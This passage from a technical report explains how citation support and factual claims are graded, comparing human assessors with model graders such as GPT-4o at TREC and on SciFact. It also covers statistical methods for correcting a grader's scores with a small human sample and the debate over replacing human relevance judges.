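| Supplied document | Whole answers, FACTS | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% and 76% accuracy |
| Open web | Claims in biographies | SAFE and BAFE | 84.5% and 89.3% accuracy |
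| Open web | Claims in research reports | SAFE and DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 55.9% and 87.2% accuracy |

The web results are not always worse, mainly because the claims differ so much in difficulty. SAFE's accuracy is nearly 30 points lower on research reports than on biographies, a larger gap than any between the two kinds of evidence. Measuring how much the search step lowers accuracy would require checking the same claims with both kinds of evidence.

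Human verdicts are also less reliable for such reports. Huang and colleagues asked specialists to check claims from their own fields and secretly included some whose correct verdicts were already known. The specialists were right on only 60.8% of these hidden claims. About 84% of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so rejecting them all would have been more accurate. The specialists must have accepted many false statements that sounded right.

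The specialists did much better when they reviewed a checker's evidence than when they started from nothing. Over three rounds with increasingly strong checkers, their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. In the first round, the checker's evidence led them to correct 22.4% of their verdicts on these claims and misled them on 2.8%. Reviewing a model's work can be a weak check, and reviewers in *A Tale of Two Graphs* approved nearly everything. But here the specialists had evidence to inspect, and they often rejected the checker's wrong verdicts.

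## Judging whether citations support what they are attached to

A claim checker looks for its own evidence, whereas citations already identify the evidence for an answer, so a grader only has to decide whether each source supports the text attached to it. People and models still disagree much more about citations than about short answers, and the share of citations judged faulty can vary about sixfold depending on the grader.

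### The "according to" test

Attribution means tying a claim to an identified source that supports it. Rashkin and colleagues formalized this as Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would accept it with "according to the source" in front of it, at a chosen level of confidence.

One of their examples is the statement that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source paragraph gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The reader has to calculate his age, but it is fair to say that Harrison was 25 according to this paragraph, so the statement passes.

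In a conversation, the system may reply only "He was 25 years old", and the annotator has to judge what the sentence means in context. Rashkin and colleagues therefore split the work into two stages. Annotators first read the system's text without the source and decide whether they understand all of it. They then see the source and decide whether it supports everything in the text. People who can see the source from the start tend to use it to fill gaps in an unclear text. In the second stage, a text fails if it has misleading wording, missing context or even one slightly altered detail.

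Five trained annotators judged each text. On the four datasets in the study, any two of them agreed 88% to 92% of the time about whether the source supported the text.

AIS does not measure quality. Rashkin and colleagues leave the reliability of sources to separate measures, and well-written text can fail the AIS test. In a test on news articles, only 54.1% of the journalists' summaries passed, compared with 99.4% of summaries from a program that copies sentences from the article.

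### Citation recall and precision

AIS gives a verdict on one piece of text. For whole answers, many researchers use two scores from a benchmark called ALCE, which *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) describes them in words that amount to these formulas:

citation recall = sentences that their cited passages support ÷ all sentences

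citation precision = citations that help to support their sentence ÷ all citations

To calculate them, a grader goes through the answer sentence by sentence. It puts together all the passages that a sentence cites and decides whether they support the whole sentence. Then it takes each citation in turn and decides whether that citation contributes anything. Here is an answer with three sentences and four citations:

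| Sentence | Cited passages | Supported? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley was 20 when *Frankenstein* came out. | A: her date of birth; B: the date of publication | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It appeared in London in three volumes. | C: a catalogue entry with both facts | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| A second edition followed in 1823, after a stage version. | D: the date of the second edition, with nothing about the stage | No | 0 of 1 |

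Recall is 2 ÷ 3 = 67% and precision is 3 ÷ 4 = 75%. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) also reports citation F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which here is 2 × 75 × 67 ÷ (75 + 67), or about 71%.

Passage D supports half of its sentence, so a person might well say that it helps, which would raise precision to 100%. ALCE gives it no credit because its grader, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, cannot detect partial support. ALCE's verdicts matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall but only 77.6% for precision. About a third of the citations it marked irrelevant were relevant.

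The example also shows why a grader measuring recall has to consider a sentence's citations together. Neither A nor B alone supports the first sentence, so a grader that checked them one at a time would fail both.

### How citations fail

A low score doesn't show what went wrong. For the sentence about London and the three volumes, the possible failures include these:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
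| No citation | The sentence has no source attached |
| Dead link | The catalogue page no longer loads |
| Irrelevant source | The link leads to a page about film versions |
| Partial support | The page gives the city but not the number of volumes |
| Contradiction | The page describes the first edition as a single volume |

A program can find missing citations and many dead links without understanding the text, but detecting the other failures requires someone to read the source. A missing citation lowers recall but not precision, while an extra, irrelevant citation does the reverse. A source that contradicts the sentence usually scores zero, just as an irrelevant one does, although the contradiction matters more to a reader because either the sentence or the source must be wrong.

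### GPT-4o and the TREC assessors

The 2024 contest that tested automatic nuggets also produced a large comparison of human and model judgments of citations. For *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) collected human labels for 10,907 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a passage it cited, from 45 systems' answers to 36 questions. (This is not the Thakur who wrote the trivia study.) The systems had to cite passages from a fixed web collection, mostly 500 to 1,000 characters long, so no source could change or disappear.

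The NIST assessors and GPT-4o chose among three labels:

- "Full support" means that the passage supports everything in the sentence.
- "Partial support" means that it supports some of the sentence but not the rest.
- "No support" means that it supports none of it.

The labels count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Weighted precision is the average score over all citations, and weighted recall is the average score over all sentences, including those without a citation, which score 0. A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but the assessors only had the budget to judge the first. In the *Frankenstein* answer, they would have seen passage A without passage B. If A counts as partial support, the three sentences score 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so precision and recall are both 67%. Adding a fourth sentence with no citation would lower recall to 50% and leave precision at 67%.

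The assessors worked from scratch on 22 of the questions. The table shows the results as percentages of 6,742 pairs, and some cells were calculated from the published totals.

| | People: full | People: partial | People: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: full | 30.4 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 46.1 |
| GPT-4o: partial | 8.9 | 11.9 | 15.1 | 35.9 |
| GPT-4o: none | 1.5 | 2.8 | 13.7 | 18.0 |
| Total | 40.8 | 24.5 | 34.7 | 100 |

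GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same label for 56.0% of the pairs, with a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient in 70% of the disagreements. Most often, it chose partial support where the assessor chose no support. Its scores averaged about 11 points higher than the assessors' across all pairs.

GPT-4o and human judges agreed much more closely on the ranking of systems. Kendall's tau between their rankings was above 0.79 on both measures, so ignoring ties, GPT-4o ordered at most about one pair of systems in ten differently from the human judges.

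### What happens when people edit a model's labels

For the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Exact agreement was 72.1%, and kappa was about 0.57.

The most likely explanation is that the label biased the assessors towards agreeing with it, as GPT-4o's draft nuggets may have done. An assessor will change a plainly wrong label, but when two labels are defensible, it is easiest to keep the one already there.

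The figures fit this account. The share of pairs that both GPT-4o and the assessors labeled "partial support" rose from 11.9% to 18.7%, while the share that GPT-4o labeled "full support" and the assessors labeled "no support" barely changed, from 5.9% to 6.3%. But the two groups of assessments covered different questions, so some of the 16-point gain may come from easier material. To measure the pull itself, researchers would have to assign the same pairs to both conditions at random.

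Seeing the label could also have made the assessors more accurate by prompting them to look for something they had missed. The specialists who reviewed DeepFact-Eval's evidence did become more accurate, but they saw its arguments, whereas the TREC assessors saw only a label. Either way, labels that people made by editing a model's labels are a poor test of that model.

### The independent recheck

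Thakur and colleagues then drew about 15 disagreements from each question, 537 in all, and had an independent judge label them from scratch. The judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST assessor 31% of the time on pairs from the first condition, and 52% and 37% of the time on pairs from the editing condition. So the judge sided with GPT-4o more often even when the assessor had seen GPT-4o's label and rejected it.

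If the independent judge was always right, and GPT-4o and the assessors were right whenever they agreed, then GPT-4o was right on about 78% of the from-scratch pairs and the assessors on about 70%. These assumptions are generous, because the recheck relied on one person and could not reveal mistakes that GPT-4o and the assessors shared.

The independent judge also applied a looser standard than either GPT-4o or the NIST assessors. On the disputed pairs, the judge chose full support half of the time, GPT-4o chose partial support about half of the time, and the NIST assessors chose no support most often. GPT-4o was therefore too lenient by NIST's standard and often too strict by the independent judge's. Llama 3.1 405B, a second model grader, agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the assessors, but this may only reflect the two models' shared tendencies.

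The disputed pairs included clear mistakes by both GPT-4o and the assessors. GPT-4o treated "police" and "security specialists" as the same thing, and sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence. The assessors missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. One sentence about Taylor Swift's relationship with Joe Jonas gave both their ages as 19. The passage gave the same ages, but an assessor marked it as no support. Another assessor marked a passage as full support for a relationship it did not mention, perhaps relying on memory.

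*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with longer questions and a different grader, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B. This grader also ranked the systems much as NIST's assessors did, so the ranking result doesn't depend on GPT-4o. The grader's scores on individual questions were more scattered.

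### Citations in research reports

Reports by AI research agents are longer than TREC answers and often cite whole scientific papers. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* examined Gemini 2.5 Flash as a grader of such reports on computer science questions. The grader scores each report on coverage of the expected points, relevance, citation precision and citation recall, then averages the four scores. A source that partly supports a claim counts towards precision, but recall requires full support.

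The researchers first asked people which report they preferred, as most such studies do. Five experts compared reports from six systems, three at a time, and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes, and 200 questions gave 600 pairs of reports. The grader's overall score matched the experts' preferences on 51.6% of the pairs, slightly below the 55% rate at which two experts agreed with each other.

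The experts' preferences reveal little about whether the grader judged the citations correctly, because an expert may prefer a badly cited report that is clearer or more complete. Citation recall alone matched their preferences on 41.9% of the pairs, and citation precision alone on 42.3%. The experts also differed in how much weight they gave to citations.

So the experts also rated each quality separately. For questions close to their own fields, the grader's recall score matched their preferences on 43.3% of pairs and their ratings of recall on 63.3%. Its precision score matched their preferences on 53.3% and their ratings of precision on 50.0%, a difference too small to be meaningful with only 60 pairs. The experts and the grader were also often judging different claims, because the experts picked five to eight central claims from each report and the grader made its own selection.

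A follow-up fixed this by giving people the same claims and source excerpts as the grader. Fifteen researchers in AI and language technology judged 80 claims. They agreed with the grader 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support, and 75% of the time on whether a single citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements about full support (about 21 of 25), the grader had accepted a claim that the researcher had not, so its leniency is clear even in a small sample. The agreement rate on full support is less certain, because with 80 claims the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 78%.

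The researchers often found claims from one system, Elicit, confusing. Without Elicit, agreement rose to 75% on full support and 81% on single citations. The paper concludes that unclear claims caused much of the disagreement. Converting every report to a common format for the study may also have made Elicit's harder to follow. The higher figures describe how the grader does on clear claims, but real reports also contain unclear ones, so the lower figures are a better guide to how it will do in practice.

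### The same citations with 3% or 18% unsupported

Researchers have known for years that this task is hard for models. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate on answers from New Bing, Microsoft's search assistant. But New Bing ran on GPT-4, and the paper warned against reading too much into the result. *AttributionBench* (2024) tested a range of models, including GPT-4, and concluded that the task was still very challenging. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached a macro-F1 of only 80%, according to *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026).

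In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of grader matters. They had four open models answer scientific questions, with and without the methods of two literature-review agents, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. They then ran five graders on the same answers. The most lenient grader marked about 3% of the citations as unsupported, and the strictest marked up to about 18%.

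They also tested the graders on 208 pairs from SciFact, where people had labelled whether a passage supports a scientific claim:

| Grader | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small trained model | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a small trained model | 25% | 97% |

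Three of the graders (AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa) give each citation a score, then use a cutoff to turn the score into a verdict. Their scores separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well, so much of the difference in the table comes from their choice of cutoff.

Goo and colleagues compared these three graders' verdicts on 300 cited sentences. They measured agreement on unsupported citations with the same F1 formula as for rubric criteria, counting flagged citations instead of criteria marked as met. Each pair of graders scored only 0.27 to 0.30 on unsupported citations, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 on supported ones. Different cutoffs explain some of the gap. If one grader flags 3 citations in 100 and another flags those same 3 and 15 more, the formula gives 2 × 3 ÷ 21 = 0.29, although they agree on which citations are worst. But GPT-4o's cutoff lies between the other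 two, so cutoffs alone can't explain why agreement was this low for all three pairs. The graders must also have disagreed about which citations were doubtful.

According to Goo and colleagues, the strict graders' higher rates come mostly from rejecting good citations. That is plausible, but the SciFact figures can't establish it because they don't apply to these answers. On SciFact, DeBERTa rejected 75% of supported claims and caught 97% of unsupported ones. At those rates it would flag at least 75% of any set of citations, but it flagged at most about 18% of the ones in these answers. Generated sentences probably stay closer to the wording of their sources than SciFact's claims do, which would make them easier to accept.

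A single model's bias can even change direction. GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors at TREC but strict on SciFact, and stricter still in *CiteGuard*, by Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025). They used 130 excerpts from computer science papers, each with one missing citation, and asked GPT-4o whether the paper originally cited was right. It accepted only 16% to 17% of these correct citations when it saw the abstract and 36% to 38% when it saw the full text, although it never accepted a wrong one. Choi and colleagues attribute this to limited knowledge of the field and sensitivity to small differences in terminology. Another reason may be that authors often cite a paper to credit an idea, and such a paper need not contain a statement that supports the sentence.

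### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues checked citations on the live web. Fourteen models acted as research agents and wrote reports on questions from a set of 130. A program extracted each citation and fetched the page. It recorded whether the page loaded, and a model grader decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. These are the percentages for five of the models:

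| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A reader who checks only that a few links work and lead to relevant pages therefore learns little about whether those pages support the claims. Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true.

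Two of the models were also tested with different limits on searches and other tool calls. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have too many sources.

Their method may exaggerate both the failures and the decline. It judges each citation separately, so a sentence that combines facts from three pages can fail on all three. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence in it, whether or not the writer meant the citation to cover them. An agent that has read more pages probably writes more sentences that combine facts from several of them.

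The team adjusted the grader after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but does not report how often it agrees with people. Given Goo and colleagues' results, it would be unwise to treat 39% or 77% as the true share of supported claims. But the gap between relevance and support is large for every model in the table, and a strict cutoff is unlikely to explain all of it.

### What makes the task hard

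The TREC assessors overlooked statements even in passages of about 1,000 characters. Models can also miss statements when a program shortens the source to save money. Goo and colleagues found that cutting passages to a fixed length made the unsupported rate appear several times higher, so they moved a window across the whole text instead. Onweller and colleagues' relevance check used only the first 5,000 characters of each page.

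For people, tables mainly make checking slower. After practice, Rashkin and colleagues' annotators took an average of 194 seconds to check a sentence against a table and 73 seconds to check a conversational answer, but agreed just as often on both. Web tables pose an extra difficulty for model graders, because software that converts a page to plain text can separate a number from its row and column headings. The grader then has to infer what the number refers to.

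Some claims need **inference** from several facts. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that the statement means the cinema versions. When the facts are on different pages, a grader also has to see all the pages at once.

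Sources that don't support a claim are harder to reject when they are on the right topic. AttrScore gave an average score of 0.20 to unrelated passages from the same research paper, but 0.50 to SciFact passages that people had labelled as unsupportive. A cutoff that caught 90% of the unrelated passages caught only 37% of the SciFact ones. Tests that create bad citations by swapping in other passages will therefore make a grader look better than it is.

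Methods differ in how much credit they give for partial support. A source that supports only half of a sentence gets no credit in ALCE and half a point at TREC. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, it counts toward precision but not recall. Requiring full support penalizes long sentences most, because each added detail might be unsupported.

Finally, the source may be unavailable. The failed links in Onweller and colleagues' study included deleted pages, paywalls, sites that block automated visitors and pages that took too long to load. If a page is blocked, the grader can't tell whether the citation was good. A page can also change after the agent has read it, making a correct citation look wrong. Saving a copy of each page when the agent reads it would prevent this. When only a source's title is available, the grader in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* can award half credit, guessing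 from the topic whether the source supports the claim.

### Unclear cases and mistakes

When a grader and a person disagree about a citation, either may be wrong, or the case may have no clear answer. The size of the disagreement can help separate mistakes from unclear cases. In TREC's from-scratch condition, the two verdicts were one step apart for 36.6% of pairs and at opposite ends of the scale for 7.4%. A passage can't support both all and none of a sentence, so the grader or the person almost certainly made a mistake when the verdicts were at opposite ends. Many of the one-step differences could come from reasonable readings of the same text.

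When a grader and a person disagree about whether a source supports a claim, checking the source often shows which is wrong. If someone can point to the line that supports the claim, as with the two ages of 19, the verdict of "no support" was an error, whoever made it. If both sides point to the same line and still disagree about whether it is enough, the label is unclear. More human verdicts also help. A grader that contradicts five people who all agree is probably wrong, but it may not be if two of the five agree with it.

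Annotators can agree with each other because they share a habit. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, two of the authors rechecked 50 examples from each of two datasets and were stricter than the trained annotators. One response named a charity founded by John Mayer, but the document's sentence about the charity called him only "Mayer". The annotators accepted the response, but the authors did not. Most of the disagreements involved this kind of vagueness, and the annotators agreed with each other more than with the authors.

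Greater expertise doesn't necessarily raise agreement with the grader either. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* reports agreement on citation recall of 63.3% when experts judged questions near their field, and 53.3% when they judged questions they had written on topics they knew intimately. The paper suggests that deeper knowledge gave them more specific expectations of how much support a claim needs. With so few pairs, the drop could also be due to chance.

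If a grader's disagreements with people mostly go in one direction, the two usually have different thresholds. When the researchers who judged the 80 claims disagreed with the grader, they were nearly always stricter, a pattern that random mistakes would not produce. An evaluator can correct for this by changing the instructions or adjusting the scores with a sample of human labels. Scattered disagreements need to be examined case by case. Rashkin and colleagues let their experts mark a case as "either option acceptable". A test set that keeps this label doesn't have to count a grader as wrong for choosing one of two defensible answers.

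## Using a small human sample to check and correct a grader

To correct a grader's score, an evaluator needs to know how often the grader rejects good answers and how often it accepts bad ones. The evaluator can measure both rates by having people grade a few hundred of the answers the grader has marked.

### Correcting a reported score

Two rates describe a grader, taking the human verdict as correct:

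- Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the grader accepts. The false-reject rate is 1 − sensitivity.
- Specificity is the share of bad answers that the grader rejects. The false-accept rate is 1 − specificity.

For the grader in the South Korean fire-safety study, sensitivity was 61.2 ÷ 72.0 = 0.85 and specificity was 27.1 ÷ 28.0 = 0.968.

A grader's reported accuracy includes the good answers it recognises and the bad ones it lets through:

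reported accuracy = sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy)

Solving for the true accuracy gives the correction:

true accuracy = (reported accuracy + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the fire-safety grader gave another system a score of 70%, the corrected score would be (0.70 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.668 ÷ 0.818, or about 82%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

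*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; not the Lee who wrote the study of swapped references) applies it to model graders and points out that the same grader can overrate weak systems and underrate strong ones. For example, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 overrates every system below 75% accuracy, underrates every system above it, and shrinks a true gap of 10 points between two systems to 6.

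The corrected score is less certain than the raw one because the two rates are estimates. Suppose the fire-safety grader marked 1,000 answers and its rates came from 200 human grades. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the margin of error around 82% would be about 7 points. If people had graded 200 of the new system's answers instead, the margin would have been about 5 points. The correction can be more precise than human grading alone if the grader is accurate enough, but none of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tested on votes from the website Chatbot Arena met that standard. The correction's main advantage is that evaluators can reuse the same 200 human grades for every later system.

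### When error rates differ between systems

Reusing error rates measured on one system works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on every system. Suppose systems A and B are both 80% accurate, but the grader's sensitivity is 0.85 on A's answers and 0.95 on B's, perhaps because B's wording is closer to the references. The grader marks 68.6% of A's answers correct and 76.6% of B's. Correcting both scores with the rates measured on A gives 80% for A and 89.8% for B, which widens the false gap from 8 points to nearly 10.

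The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, so a small J turns a small error into a large one. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case among the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both systems with one set of rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points. J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so checking the rates for each system would have clearly revealed the problem. Applying the same formula with separate rates removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

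Comparing J between systems does not always reveal when a shared correction will mislead. In mathematics, the two systems were nearly tied and J did not differ significantly between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each system and treating a good result as necessary but not sufficient.

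### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), corrects the score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Suppose a system has answered 5,200 questions, and people grade 200 of the answers, chosen at random. The evaluator then takes three steps:

1. Average the model's grades over the large set, here the other 5,000 answers. The grader accepts 72% of them.
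2. For each of the 200 answers in the sample, subtract the model's grade (1 or 0) from the human grade. The result is +1 for a false reject, −1 for a false accept and 0 if they agree. With 22 false rejects and 2 false accepts, the average is 20 ÷ 200, or +10 points.
3. Add the two numbers, which gives 82%.

As a formula:

PPI estimate = average model grade (large set) + average of (human grade − model grade) (sample)

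In the sample, people accepted 160 answers (80%) and the grader accepted 140 (70%). Human grades alone would have given an estimate of 80%. The PPI estimate is higher because the grader accepted a larger share of the other answers (72%), which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than average.

If N is the size of the large set and n the size of the sample, the uncertainty is

standard error = √(variance of model grades ÷ N + variance of differences ÷ n)

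Here that is √(0.202 ÷ 5,000 + 0.11 ÷ 200) = 0.024, which gives a margin of about 4.8 points, compared with 5.5 for the human grades alone. A refinement called PPI++ takes a weighted average of the PPI and human-only estimates, with the weight chosen to reduce the uncertainty. In this example the weight on PPI is about 0.6, and the margin falls to 4.0 points. If the grader is useless, that weight falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human grades.

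PPI needs human grades for each system it scores. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimated lead of 14.9 points was too large. PPI also fails if the human-graded sample has a different mix of answers from the system being scored. On the fire-safety answers, human grades averaged 9.9 points higher than the grader's. If the same grader marked a system that was only 30% accurate, the uncorrected score would be 27.7%, and adding the old difference would give 37.6%. The sensitivity and specificity formula would give the correct 30%, provided the grader's rates had stayed the same. Lee and colleagues prefer that formula for this reason, but PPI++ is safer for an evaluator who can get human grades on a fresh sample from each system.

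With few human grades, either method can give an estimate that is far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar et al., 2026) estimates a system's failure rate and the grader's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within limits set by the human sample. If the grader caught 17 of 20 failures in that sample, for example, the estimate of its catch rate would be kept between about 72% and 91%. The limits add some bias but make the estimated failure rate less variable. The average squared error fell by up to 9% compared with other methods, and by up to 30% when answers were also grouped by the grader's confidence. The gains were largest when there were the fewest human labels.

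### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that such methods cannot cut the required human labels by more than half if the grader is no more accurate than the system it grades, even with unlimited model grades.

Here "no more accurate" means that the grader's verdicts are right at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the system's answers are. The proof also assumes yes-or-no grades, a random human sample and an unbiased method. It treats the grader as a black box, so the method can't use any information about individual questions. Shen and colleagues accept some bias, so the theorem doesn't cover their method.

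The intuition is that strong systems make few mistakes, and a grader that makes just as many can't reliably say which answers are wrong. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and the grader gives 10 wrong verdicts. If all 10 are false accepts, the grader accepts everything and provides no information. If all 10 are false rejects, it catches every bad answer but also flags 10 good ones, so half of its flags are wrong. The saving depends on the correlation r between human and model grades:

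most that each human label can be worth = 1 ÷ (1 − r²)

In the false-reject case, r² is 0.44, so each human label combined with the grader's scores gives at most as much information as 1.8 human labels alone. Under the theorem's conditions, r² never exceeds 0.5, so this number never exceeds 2.

In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain stayed below 2 except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below 2. But on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used each grader's own answers as the key instead of giving it the correct ones, which is a hard test on questions the grader can't answer.

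A correct reference can make the grader much more accurate than the system. Dorner and colleagues say larger savings are possible when grading is much easier than answering, though they do not discuss references. They also show that if the grader makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system, the limit for PPI rises from 2 to 2 ÷ ε. Suppose a system is right on 60% of hard factual questions, and a grader with references gives wrong verdicts on 1% of its answers, split evenly between the two kinds of error. Then ε is 1 ÷ 40 and the limit is 80, but the actual gain by the correlation formula would be about 24. The fire-safety grader, with its 11.7% of wrong verdicts, would make each human label worth about 2.3 labels without a grader.

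The original limit applies again when systems come close to a perfect score. If 2% of the references are wrong and a system is 98% accurate, a grader that follows the references makes about as many mistakes as the system, so using it can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. An evaluator would notice this only if the people grading the sample checked the facts instead of relying on the same references.

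### A test for replacing an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a formal rule for deciding whether a model may stand in for a human annotator. At least three people label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. With annotators A, B and C, the test goes like this:

1. Set A aside. For each item, count how many of the others agree with the model and how many agree with A.
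2. Work out how often the model does at least as well as A, and how often A does at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than A's share minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the factor-of-two limit.)
4. Repeat for B and C, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, which here means two of the three.

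Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. Without examples in the prompt, at least one of six models passed on eight of ten datasets, in tasks such as labelling restaurant reviews and images of skin lesions. The result depends largely on the choice of ε. Nearly every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and passed when it was above 0.3.

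The suggested allowances are too generous for short answers with references. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 answers and a model wrongly rejects 10. The model does at least as well as each expert on 90% of the answers, and each expert does at least as well as the model on 100%. This 10-point difference is well within the allowance of 20, so the model passes, although the score it gives the system is 10 points too low. The test is useful for deciding whether a model can replace one annotator, but an evaluator would still have to correct the score.

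Even a consistent grader needs to be checked against human grades. Norman and colleagues repeated the same pairwise comparisons several times with each of 16 models. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. But when it saw every pair of replies in both orders, it chose the reply in one position about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased judge. They recommend that evaluators swap the order of the replies, repeat the run at least three times, report kappa and use at least two benchmarks. This order bias is specific to pairwise judging, but repeated runs would also fail to reveal that a reference-based grader is always too strict.

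### The case against full replacement

Some researchers in search evaluation object to replacing human assessors with a model, even when its grades closely match theirs. In that field, assessors decide which documents are relevant to a query, and a search system scores well if it ranks those documents first. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that these judgments set an upper limit on what an evaluation can measure. If a model makes them, a system that finds a relevant document the model missed loses points even though it did better than the model. And if the model were the best available judge of relevance, developers would use it as the search system.

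Dorner and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the key consists of a model's answers, which are right on 80 of 100 questions. Two better systems get the same 80 right, plus 5 more for the first and 15 more for the second. Each extra correct answer contradicts the key, so the first system scores 95 and the second scores 85, even though the second is more accurate.

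*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) adds evidence from the 2024 TREC contest. Upadhyay and colleagues had concluded that a model-based tool, UMBRELA, could replace human assessors, partly because its ranking of 75 systems correlated with the human ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, though people had judged only 27 queries, so some of that drop is noise. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) likewise points out that including many weak systems can raise the correlation even if the model can't tell the best ones apart.

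The automatic grader, UMBRELA, ranked a system built to exploit it 5th, but people ranked that system 28th. The system gathered results from 15 search runs and used GPT-4o to pick the best, so it chose passages much as the grader did. Honest developers might do the same, because having UMBRELA reorder a system's results also improved its human scores. Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every system did this. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five, where UMBRELA put seven of the ten pairs in the opposite order from people. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA but 0.68 to 0.72 with people.

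A grader can also favour systems like itself even when no one is trying to exploit it. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026), models that reorder search results served as judges, and each scored itself highest, followed by other models from the same family. Graders without a reference answer show a similar self-preference.

One reply is that human labels are noisy too. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) reports that models' agreement with people approaches or exceeds the agreement between two people. Soboroff concedes that assessors make mistakes, that another assessor would judge differently, and that a human answer key, like a model's, limits the performance an evaluation can measure. But Clarke and Dietz treat people as the standard because search exists to serve them. That argument is strong for relevance, which depends on what a person needs, and weaker for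 facts such as the date an album was certified Gold. The systems being tested are also less likely to share a human's mistakes than a model grader's.

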